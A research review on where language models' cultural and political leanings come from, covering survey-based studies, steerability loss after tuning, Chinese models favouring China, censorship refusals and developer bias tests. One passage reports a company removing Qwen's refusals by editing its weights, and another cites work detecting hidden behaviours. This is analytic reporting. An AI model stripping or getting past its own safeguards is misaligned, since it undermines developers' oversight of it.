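If pretraining text determines a model's values, a model pretrained on a lot of Chinese text should lean towards Chinese values. *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (2025) reports this kind of pattern. On individualism, the model it calls "Western-centric" scored 0.91 for alignment with the United States and 0.45 for alignment with China. The paper attributes such differences to the training data, but models from different developers also differ in their post-training, which could explain them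 too.

*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru et al., 2026) compares two American models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 70B, with two Chinese ones, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 72B. The models agreed or disagreed with 281 statements from the debating site Kialo, and the researchers scored the answers on the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of national culture, which include individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. As groups, the models followed the pattern of their own countries on all six. For instance, the American models generally agreed that "Unpaid internships should be banned", while the Chinese models tended to disagree. The researchers interpret that disagreement as acceptance of hierarchy.

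However, this comparison used only the statements on which the two groups gave different answers, which exaggerates the contrast. When the team used all the statements, Qwen still resembled China but DeepSeek did not. DeepSeek scored about as low as the American models on acceptance of hierarchy and the highest of the four on indulgence. In English, the models did not group by country. For example, on long-term orientation (measured from −2 to 2), GPT and Qwen both scored 0.18, while Llama and DeepSeek both scored 1.09.

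Negru and colleagues suspect that post-training is the cause, arguing that developers are unlikely to have deliberately manipulated anything as large as the web. This argument is weak, because a developer can unintentionally change the values in pretraining data by including more pages in one language. The team tested no base models, so the results don't favour either pretraining or post-training as the explanation.

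The Inglehart-Welzel cultural map places countries on two axes, from survival to self-expression values and from traditional to secular values, according to how their residents answer ten survey questions. Tao and colleagues (2024) placed five GPT models on this map near English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and attributed the result to training data. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the test with twelve models, including three sizes of Qwen 2.5, which Alibaba trained heavily on Chinese text. All three Qwen models landed in the self-expression half of the map, as did every other model the researchers could place.

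This counts against an explanation based on data alone, though not decisively. The two smaller Qwen models, but not the largest, were by far the most secular in the study, which is arguably a move in China's direction.

The Arabic model AceGPT is a less useful case. It refused to answer the question about national pride, so Nguyen and Ahmad could not place it on the map. When they substituted the midpoint of the scale for the missing answer, as an illustration, its nearest neighbours were in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern country nearby. But they describe the Arabic text as part of AceGPT's post-training. If so, the result fits the post-training explanation no better than the pretraining one. They also asked every question in English, which may have hidden what the models had learned from Arabic or Chinese text.

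In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) had an American, a Polish and a Chinese model answer one question, on the importance of God, as people of various ages, sexes and levels of education. No model did best on its home country. The Chinese model, Qwen3 4B, matched Chinese respondents worse than any model matched any other population. This is only modest evidence because the study used a single question and had to use Slovakia in place of Poland.

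*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tests post-training more directly by comparing base and tuned models. The models chose between following a local custom and allowing a personal preference, as when a guest in India can wait for the host or start eating while the food is hot. Tuning made Llama much more likely to allow the preference and Qwen slightly more likely, but it made Mistral and DeepSeek more likely to follow the custom. Qwen and DeepSeek are both Chinese models, yet they moved in opposite directions, so the particular post-training evidently matters more than the developer's country.

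Neither explanation is enough alone. Shared web text would explain why models from several countries have a similar default, although developers training on each other's outputs could have the same effect. But the American lead that Ryan and colleagues measured grew after pretraining, so post-training must have contributed to it.

Findings on the effect of the prompt's language also conflict. In Liu and colleagues' study, asking in Chinese raised the models' average match with Chinese opinion from 0.812 to 0.837. Negru and colleagues found that changing the language usually made no significant difference. The studies used different tasks, which probably explains the conflicting results. Liu and colleagues asked models to state percentages, and a model doing this in Chinese will naturally describe Chinese people. Negru and colleagues asked for the model's own verdict after it had set out arguments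 on both sides.

### Is a values survey a fair test of a model?

Nguyen and Ahmad's main concern is whether such surveys measure anything stable in a model. For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models

Suppose a model's answers on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.5 across repeated runs and 1.0 across wordings, and the average answers of the twelve models have a standard deviation of 1.2. The ratio of noise to the spread between models is (0.5 + 1.0)/1.2, or 1.25, so the noise is larger than the typical difference between models.

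The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%). Even a large model, GPT-4o, exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions. Changing the prompt's tone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between countries. When the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable was reworded, Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its first answer in 25 of 29 versions.

The ratio's denominator is the variation between models, so the ratio can be high simply because the models resemble each other. If all twelve gave nearly the same very liberal answer, it could be high even though every model was plainly far from Egyptian opinion. The map is therefore poor at ranking models against each other, but the finding that they all sit on the self-expression side is much more reliable. Röttger and colleagues found the same with the Political Compass, where the direction of the lean was stable but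 its strength was not.

Refusals are harder to deal with. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer questions about homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and these are among the questions that best distinguish cultures. A survey can reveal less about any values a model still has when its developer has trained it more thoroughly to avoid contested subjects.

Even perfectly stable answers from a model might not mean what the same answers mean from a person. The ten questions are about happiness, national pride and signing petitions, and it's unclear what a model's answers to them measure.

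### The same average, fewer views

Here are three invented models answering a question on a five-point scale, where 1 is "strongly disagree" and 5 is "strongly agree":

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 3 | 1.10 |
| Tuned model A | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3 | 0 |
| Tuned model B | 15% | 0% | 70% | 0% | 15% | 3 | 1.10 |

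After tuning, model A no longer gives any of the answers that made up 60% of the base model's responses, and none of its answers disagree with the statement. Model B no longer gives moderate answers. A study that reported only averages would miss both changes, and the standard deviation reveals only the loss in model A.

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tracked this kind of loss through the training of Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1 70B. The models read short descriptions of World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries and predicted their answers to six questions. The spread below is the standard deviation of a model's answers divided by that of the real answers, so 1 is ideal:

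| Stage | Spread | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After SFT | 0.59 | 51.2% |
| After DPO | 0.64 | 49.7% |
| Finished model | 0.60 | 50.6% |

SFT halved the spread and made the predictions only slightly more accurate. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have been right 52.6% of the time, more often than any of these models. The base model varied more than real people do and its wrong predictions were further off, so some of the lost spread was noise. But the tuned models varied far less than people do. The base model also needed a different prompt format, which may account for part of the change.

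Ziaei fine-tuned the DPO version on other questions from the survey, which raised its accuracy to 57.9% but lowered its spread to 0.50. The spread was only 0.11 for Nigeria, compared with 0.70 to 0.87 for the rich Western democracies. Sampling answers instead of always taking the most probable one changed only 3.7% of them. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) also reports a trade-off between matching cultures and keeping diversity.

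In one case from Czolgowski and Iyasele, the Polish model played an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, and about 90% of its answers rated the importance of God 5 out of 10. Among real men in that group, 37% chose 10.

### Default collapse and lost steerability

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues argued in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) that a model should be able to serve people who disagree. It could do this by presenting the range of reasonable answers, adopting a particular perspective on request, or giving each answer as often as people in a population do. They warned that standard alignment might make models worse at the last of these.

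*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) focuses on in-context steerability, a model's ability to adopt a perspective on request. Default collapse is a separate problem, in which a model almost always gives the same perspective when the user hasn't asked for one. A collapsed default can be harmless if the model is still steerable. For example, an assistant may suggest a meat recipe by default, as long as it stops when the user turns out to be vegan.

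To see how training affects cultural values and the range of views, the team used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question has two reasonable answers, from opposite ends of one of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. The team trained a separate copy of each model towards each end of each dimension, for 12 runs per model. They held out 1,536 questions for testing, including every question about work and family.

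They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama. They use "base model" to mean the model as it was before their own training. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, had already been through OpenAI's post-training.

The tests asked for the model's choice without guidance, then for its choice under an instruction to follow each perspective. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions. A third test, of recognition, asked which answer matched a described perspective. For Llama, SFT had these effects on the held-out questions:

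| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% |
| Follows both perspectives when told to | 88% | 0.9% |
| Recognises the answers for both perspectives | 76% | 11% |

(The 50% is automatic, because the researchers average over training in both directions.) Steerability had fallen to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 training steps. The loss was just as severe for questions about work and family, so the models had learned a general preference rather than a set of answers.

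The multiple-choice results overstate the damage, however. Llama almost never picked the option it had been trained against, but it could still argue for that side when asked to answer in its own words. A judge model rated how well it did so from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, and the score fell from 6.28 to 5.12.

### How much pressure does it take?

In the RLHF runs, the outcome depended on the KL penalty. With the penalty's weight β at 0.2, Llama chose the trained side by default on 52% of questions. At 0.05 it did so on 69%, and at 0.02 on 90%. (Dierking and colleagues use β for the reciprocal of this weight, so their numbers run the other way.)

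The team also simulated raters who disagree, by reversing the preferred answer on some of the training questions. With the weakest penalty, 0.001, the results were:

| Training questions that favour the trained side | Trained side chosen by default |
|---|---|
| 100% | 92% |
| 75% | 93% |
| 55% | 70% |

A three-to-one majority thus had the same effect as unanimity, largely because of the reward model. After training on the 75% data, the reward model scored the majority's side higher on nearly every question, including those where the label favored the minority, so the minority's view had disappeared before the assistant's own training began.

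These RLHF figures are less certain than the SFT ones because in most of the RLHF runs, the model put less than 40% of its probability on the two permitted answers. In free text, the runs with the strongest penalties were among the least steerable, the opposite of what the researchers' general account predicts.

When GPT-4.1 mini was trained with DPO, its default range of views collapsed almost completely at every setting. But with the strongest penalty, the model could still follow both perspectives on more than 80% of questions, compared with less than 25% with the weakest.

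### Is the other view gone?

When steering failed, the model usually also failed the recognition test on the same question. This suggests that it could no longer tell which answer matched the other perspective, and was not just refusing to give it. Dierking and colleagues then trained the collapsed Llama models only to recognise which answer matched which perspective. Steerability rose from near zero to 95%, and the models still chose the trained side by default on 90% of questions.

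Such a quick recovery implies that most of what the models knew about the opposing view had survived. Ordinary prompts could not elicit it, but brief training brought it back. The recognition and steering prompts are worded alike, so part of the improvement may come from practice with the format.

The pattern was weaker on political questions. The team repeated the SFT experiment with 719 Pew questions on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans take opposite sides. Before this training, Llama already gave the liberal answer to 82% of the test questions and was steerable on only 46%, so it had less steerability to lose than a model without a strong lean. One-sided training lowered steerability to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%.

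All these runs deliberately trained a model towards one side, which is very different from ordinary post-training. They show what a consistent slant can do, and commercial models presumably lose much less. But Dierking and colleagues cite other work in which released tuned models were less steerable than their base models across a wide range of tasks, so some loss of steerability seems normal.

They also propose a way to limit default collapse. The developer specifies how often each perspective should appear, and training penalises the model for departing from that mix. In theory, the resulting share of each perspective is proportional to

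(share under ordinary RLHF)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α

where α, between 0 and 1, grows with the strength of the new penalty. If ordinary RLHF would produce a 99/1 split and the target is 50/50, an α of 0.5 gives about 91/9. The minority view is nine times as common as before, though still far from equal.

In early tests on two pairs of dimensions, a practical version moved the mix closer to the target while the model learned to favour one side of another dimension. It checks the mix across all relevant prompts together, so a model could meet the target by always taking one side on travel plans and the other on careers. A user who asks about only one of these topics would still get a single view.

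## Do models come to favour their developer's country?

In cultural surveys, models do not consistently share the values of their developer's country, but a model could still take that country's side in a dispute. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared base and tuned models from seven developers and found that post-training usually moved a model in the direction its origin would suggest. The evidence is strong for one model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but much weaker for models in general.

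### Taking sides in invented disputes

The researchers wrote 79 short accounts of disputes between two countries. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace, and B shoots it down, killing the crew. A blames a navigation error, but B says the incursion was deliberate. Other scenarios involve espionage, trade, border clashes and sovereignty. The researchers replaced A and B with each of the 28 possible pairs from a set of eight countries, asked models which country had acted more justifiably, and recorded the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B".

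Each type of dispute had some versions that named the aggressor first and others that named the defender first. The researchers also swapped which country was A and which was B, then averaged the results to cancel any bias towards one letter. Suppose the log-odds favour China by 1.5 when China is A, and favour the other country by 0.5 when China is B. The average is (1.5 − 0.5)/2, or 0.5 in favour of China.

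They then asked which country had acted *less* justifiably. A model that really favours China should now pick the other country. The researchers kept only the scenarios in which the preference reversed in at least 70% of the 42 combinations of model and language (English, French and Chinese), which left 31 of the 79 scenarios. Choosing scenarios by the models' answers could exaggerate the size of an effect, but every reported effect had the same direction under a looser filter that kept 75 scenarios.

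These are the scores for China in English, in log-odds:

| Model | Developer's country | Base | Tuned | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | China | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 9B | China | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | China | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | China | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |
| Gemma 4 8B | United States | about −0.3 | −1.01 | about −0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | United States | about −0.2 | −0.96 | about −0.7 |
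| Mistral 7B | France | −0.73 | −2.77 | −2.04 |

(The approximate figures follow from the published averages.)

Qwen's base score of −0.15 means odds of 0.86 to 1 in favour of China, which is nearly even. The tuned score of +2.91 means odds of about 18 to 1, so the odds rose about 21-fold. The paper's abstract calls this an 18-fold shift, but 18 is the tuned model's odds rather than the size of the change.

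Qwen's preference went in the same direction under three other wordings of the question, and just over half of it remained when the researchers told the model to be as neutral as possible. The preference also extended to invented countries, which Qwen cannot have read about. The model rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest.

### Is this a general rule?

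Six of the seven shifts were toward the developer's country. If the directions were random, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight (p = 0.125), so the count alone is not significant. The result is significant in a test that also uses the sizes of the shifts (p = 0.032).

But the second result depends on including GLM. Without it, the same test on the published shifts gives a p-value of about 0.07. Bladon and Bent describe the other six base models as near neutral, but GLM's already had strong preferences between countries. Post-training shrank those preferences, whereas it enlarged every other model's. The researchers suspect that GLM's released "base" model had already been trained on some instruction data.

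Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Baichuan was statistically indistinguishable from neutral, GLM was very slightly against China, and Yi moved in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts.

For the Western models, "the developer's direction" means against China, not necessarily in favour of the developer's own country. Their preference for other countries over China was strongest for Indonesia, Canada and Australia and weakest for the United States, which would be surprising if Google and Meta had taught their models to favour the United States. When asked in English, the French-made Mistral scored France at −1.46, or more than 4 to 1 against.

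When asked in French, Mistral scored France at +0.45, or about 1.6 to 1 in favour. Five other tuned models also favoured France in French, according to the paper's table, and Gemma's score was higher (+0.57), although the paper describes Mistral as the only tuned model to favour France. Mistral does stand out for the size of the change from its base version. That change is uncertain, because the tuned model's compliance was only 9% in English, compared with 60% in French. The base version's compliance was 0.04%, so the starting point is hardly usable either.

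### Qwen's written answers

The researchers also asked the tuned models to explain their reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing. Qwen then picked China's action as more justified almost exactly as often as Indonesia's, because it tended to pick whichever country came second. Its probabilities at the moment of choosing still favoured China by about 2.3 to 1, but a user would see only the choice.

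Mistral and Gemma, by contrast, sided with China's opponent in about 70% to 75% of their written answers. These figures are imprecise because each model wrote only 60 answers, but they suggest that the 18-to-1 odds greatly overstate how often an ordinary user would see Qwen defend China in disputes like these.

### Is it the humans?

The paper's title claims more than its experiment can show. Comparing a base model with its tuned version shows at which stage a preference becomes visible, but not whether people caused it. Post-training uses data too, much of it written by other models. Bladon and Bent had no information about the people who rated answers for these developers. They say they cannot separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of RLHF or safety training, or tell whether a preference was a deliberate aim or a side effect.

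They also concede that the base models may have preferences that the test doesn't draw out. This is less of a worry for Qwen, whose base model answered in the right format 99.8% of the time. But it could have chosen a letter without making much use of the story. The safest conclusion is that a strong preference for China became measurable in Qwen only after post-training.

### Eleven newer models on US-China tensions

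Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, tested newer commercial models on real disputes. They wrote a statement and its reverse on each of seven topics, such as whether a formal US commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it. Using both versions cancels out any tendency to agree with whatever a statement says. Each model answered both versions 64 times in English and 64 times in Mandarin.

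On a scale from −2 (pro-China) to +2 (pro-US), the five Chinese models averaged −0.75. All scored below zero, though GLM's lean was only borderline significant. The five American models averaged +0.12 and ranged from −0.28 to +0.52. France's Mistral was close to zero.

Those averages combine the two languages, and the results differ considerably in English alone. In the published English scores, DeepSeek still leaned clearly towards China, at −0.90, but the other four Chinese models averaged between −0.16 and +0.10. Some American models leaned towards their own side, with GPT-4o mini at +0.77 and Grok 4.3 at +0.51. A score near zero can also reflect refusals to take a side, which count as zero, rather than balanced opinions. ByteDance's model declined to take a side in 58% of its answers.

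All 11 models moved towards China when asked in Mandarin, by 0.84 on average. Asking in Portuguese moved them by only 0.12, so most of the effect does not come from switching away from English.

The gap between Chinese and American models was widest on Taiwan (1.50) and Xinjiang (1.18), and almost absent on China's alternatives to the dollar (0.14). This suggests that a developer's country matters most where the Chinese government's position is firmest. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) likewise found differences by region and language in how 19 models described 3,991 political figures. Both studies tested finished models, so neither shows which training stage produced the differences.

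Models don't favour their developer's country in every task. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) asked 12 American and 12 Chinese models for help with gaining power or taking it from somebody else, and varied the nationalities of the two parties. Models from both countries were slightly more willing to help others take power from Americans than to help Americans take power from others, although the researchers had expected the bias to follow the developer's country. Deciding whom to help is a different task from judging who is right, but a general bias towards the developer's country should have affected both.

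### What Chinese law requires

The direction in which a model's leanings shift is chosen if the developer intended it, and incidental if it resulted from training for another purpose. Chinese developers' legal duties about political content are the clearest reason to suspect that a direction was chosen.

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion, promotes separatism or harms "the nation's image". Article 8 requires developers to give annotators clear rules and legal training. Under Article 14, a company that discovers illegal content must correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model.

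China's national standard *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) bars developers from using a data source if more than 5% of a sample contains "illegal and unhealthy information". Annotators must pass an assessment that covers the relevant laws, and at least 90% of a model's sampled output must be free of the listed risks. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and 01.AI, the developer of Yi, helped draft the standard. It came too late to affect the models that Bladon and Bent tested, but a February 2024 version, translated by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, already included guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history.

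These rules could affect both training stages, since they cover data selection, annotation and later corrections. They don't require developers to side with China in a dispute over airspace. Article 4 requires developers to prevent discrimination by nationality. Read literally, that would forbid the preference that Bladon and Bent found in Qwen.

The Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a foreigner who downloads an open model. But a developer that releases the same model at home and abroad would pass on the effects of compliance to foreign users.

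### Refusals on sensitive subjects

Refusals are the best evidence that developers act on these duties. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

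Pan and Xu also tested other explanations. If Chinese training text were the main cause, the language of the question should strongly affect how often a model refuses, because the model would draw on different text in each language. Models did refuse more in Chinese than in English, but the difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. If Chinese models refused more simply because they were less capable, or built for a different market, they should also have refused far more often than American models on 30 less sensitive topics, but the gap on those topics was much smaller.

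The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before the Measures took effect, which might explain its low refusal rate. But its academic origins might also explain it, and this is only one model. Pan and Xu stress that their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals, but they cite the regulator's account of a 2025 enforcement campaign, in which Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies improved their filters for politically sensitive content.

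*R1dacted* (2025) calls a refusal "local censorship" when one developer's model refuses a topic that other developers' models will discuss. Some refusals, however, come from a filter outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's service sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. Such a filter is clearly deliberate, but it isn't evidence of whether or how training changed the model's leanings.

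Open models also refuse, even though they run without such a filter. Interpretic AI, a company that releases modified models, reported that Qwen3.8-27B censored its answers to 98 of Pan and Xu's 113 most sensitive questions, but to only four after the company edited the model's weights. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), nobody had replicated the result by the start of November. If the result holds, the edit removed something that blocked answers the model could already write, though those answers may not be correct.

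Some refusals may be ordinary caution. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often when asked about Chinese political figures, and two Russian models when asked about Russian ones. But Google's Gemini, with its safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. The study also counted some answers as refusals when the model only said it did not know the person.

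Not all Chinese models avoid criticising the government. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, and the model's answer began with "Yes". However, Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that when the German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on 967 sensitive topics, they gave balanced answers in only 17% to 41% of cases. In the rest, they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused.

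### Did anyone choose the favouritism?

There is fairly good evidence that the refusals are intentional. A regulator enforces a legal duty, and refusals differ sharply between sensitive and less sensitive topics. The evidence that favouritism in disputes is intentional is weak. None of these studies had access to a developer's instructions to annotators or to the Chinese models' post-training data.

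Refusing to answer and favouring China also do not go together as one might expect if both came from a single policy. Baichuan's model refused more than any other in Pan and Xu's study, yet Baichuan 2 showed almost no preference for China in Bladon and Bent's. Qwen's preference was about as strong on routine matters such as trade and espionage as on politically charged ones such as sovereignty and nuclear programmes. A developer training only for legal compliance would have little reason to teach a model to favour China in routine disputes, such as those over fishing.

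Favouritism towards China may be an unintended effect of deliberate training. A developer could train a model to follow the official line on Taiwan and Xinjiang, and the model could then favour China on subjects the developer never had in mind. Graham and colleagues saw this kind of spread when 200 lessons on economics changed GPT-4.1's answers on criminal justice. This explanation would also fit the results for "Zhaodong". However, nobody has tested it for Qwen, and Yi, whose developer worked under the same laws, moved slightly the other way.

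Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found that the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 differed internally on prompts about sensitive Chinese topics, while a Llama 2 pair did not. The researchers declined to call the difference in Qwen2.5 deliberate.

Annotators are another possible source of this favouritism. Those who have studied the rules may, out of caution, give higher ratings to answers that flatter China, even when the rules don't require it. No published data show how much this matters.

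A model can also pick up a leaning for or against a country from another model. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 carries over to models trained on its answers ("distilled" models). A developer that trains a model on R1's answers could therefore pass on refusals, and perhaps favouritism, without any political aim. The Olmo 3 team evidently saw a similar risk when it removed examples that reflected "Chinese political values". Copying could also explain Yi's shift against China if 01.AI trained it on answers from American models, but nobody has shown that it did.

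No comparable law requires Western developers to turn their models against China, so the shifts in Llama, Gemma and Mistral are more likely incidental. Training a model to support human rights or a free press might make it more critical of China's government, and this could affect its answers about an unrelated dispute over airspace. That would explain why these models shifted against China without favouring the United States.

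### Can state media matter as well?

Bladon and Bent present their results as a challenge to the view that bias comes from pretraining data. Waight and colleagues, however, found that scripted Chinese news added before post-training still affected a model's answers afterwards. Both findings can be right, because Waight and colleagues varied the added text and kept the post-training the same, while Bladon and Bent measured how much each developer's post-training changed its own model. A model can change a lot in post-training and still give different answers than it would have with other pretraining text.

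The studies also asked different questions. Waight and colleagues asked about China's leaders and political system, which state media covers extensively. Bladon and Bent asked about an invented aircraft over Indonesia, which state media does not cover, and left out Taiwan, Xinjiang, Hong Kong and Tiananmen, where official text is probably most influential.

The other difference is language, as Bladon and Bent's main results are for English, while scripted news had its largest effect in Chinese. In Bladon and Bent's data, all seven base models, which no developer had yet tuned, scored China higher when the scenarios were in Chinese. By chance, all seven would shift in the same direction about 1.6% of the time. Excluding Mistral and GLM, whose base scores are unreliable, the shifts were small (0.06 to 0.32), but they were in the direction we would expect if Chinese text had influenced the models.

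Post-training did not reliably enlarge this effect. Five of the seven tuned models favoured China more in Chinese than in English, but the average shift was not significantly larger than in the base models. In Guey and colleagues' study, having a Chinese developer and asking in Mandarin each moved the score by about 0.85 towards China, and the two effects were mostly additive. This is consistent with the text in a language and the developer's choices contributing separately, but it isn't proof, because Chinese developers probably also use more Chinese text in pretraining.

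Qwen's base model is the best evidence against a simple version of the pretraining account. Bladon and Bent describe its pretraining text as mostly Chinese, yet it scored about −0.02 in Chinese, which is almost exactly neutral. Training on a lot of Chinese text was evidently not enough to make it favour China in invented disputes. That training may still have affected what the model would write about the Communist Party. Asking Qwen's base and tuned versions Waight and colleagues' questions in both languages could test this.

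## Can developers train a political lean away?

American developers say they do not want their assistants to lean left or right. Their own tests suggest they have mostly succeeded, while outside tests keep finding a left lean. Much of this conflict arises because the tests count different things as bias. None of them compares a finished assistant with its base model, so even a perfect score would not show that training had removed a lean.

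### What developers aim for

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how the company trains Claude to be politically neutral. Since early 2024, it has used reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a written list of character traits. One trait is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Another is to discuss abortion, gun control and immigration without giving a personal opinion. Anthropic also includes similar guidance in Claude's system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation on Anthropic's own site.

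Nearly all of these traits concern what Claude expresses. The reward depends only on the answer, so a model could earn it either by losing a lean or by learning not to show one. The trait about acknowledging the importance of traditional values alongside progressive ones is a partial exception, because it might change the content of an answer as well as its tone.

Developers also have a commercial reason to care. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order requiring the language models that federal agencies buy to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Under the order, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. An unintended lean from web text does not clearly break that rule. Fortune (2025) reported that complaints about bias had become a business risk for the whole industry.

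### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) treats bias as a set of behaviours. The company wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative version begins by claiming that the country is being invaded. A version of GPT-5 graded each answer for five faults:

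- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other when the user didn't ask for that
- refusing a political question without a good reason

On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, the older models scored 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o) at worst. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero.

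Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objects that OpenAI never really defines bias and instead targets particular behaviours. That seems right, and it limits what the score can show about a lean. A model that flatters every user's politics could get the same average score as one that always sides with the left. The best evidence of a lean in one direction is that charged liberal prompts made the models less objective than charged conservative prompts did. A left-of-centre lean would produce that pattern, but so would liberal prompts that were more provocative than the conservative ones.

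OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The company acknowledges that this is partly because few users ask politically slanted questions. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If 5.75% of ChatGPT's responses were political too, a rate of 0.01% overall would mean about one biased response in every 575 political ones, which is still low but about 17 times the overall rate.

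### Anthropic's paired prompts

In Anthropic's test, a model gets the same request twice with the politics reversed, such as one prompt about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. The test has 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine types of task, including essays, stories, jokes and analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. A model would get a low score if it wrote three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

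In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on this measure of even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because the Claude models had a system prompt that asked for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt.

Sonnet was also grading its own answers. When GPT-5 graded the pairs instead, it agreed with Sonnet on 92% of them, more than the 85% agreement in a similar exercise with human graders. The two models disagreed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer looked helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request.

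Newer Claude models score higher still. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, describes the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. Anthropic reported a score of 99% for all three Claude 5.5 models the following month, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on a machine-run news site. The site ran 36 mirrored pairs of its own on two of the models, and a judge from outside Anthropic rated 34 to 36 of them as even-handed. Thirty-six pairs are too few to check a figure of 99%, because a model with a true rate of 92% would still pass all 36 about one time in twenty.

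A more basic limitation is that most of the prompts tell the model which side to argue. A speechwriter with firm opinions could write equally good speeches for both parties and score 99%. The test therefore mostly measures something close to what Dierking and colleagues call steerability, and a steerable model can still have a strong default lean.

### The Washington Post's audit

An audit in June 2026 left the choice of side to the models. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, describes how The Washington Post put political questions to six models and told them to answer in no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level. The questions came from researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford. A reporter read each answer and recorded whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean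 left on political questions* lists the share of one-sided left-leaning answers:

| Model | Developer | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 70% |
| Arya | Gab, a right-wing social media site | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 7% |

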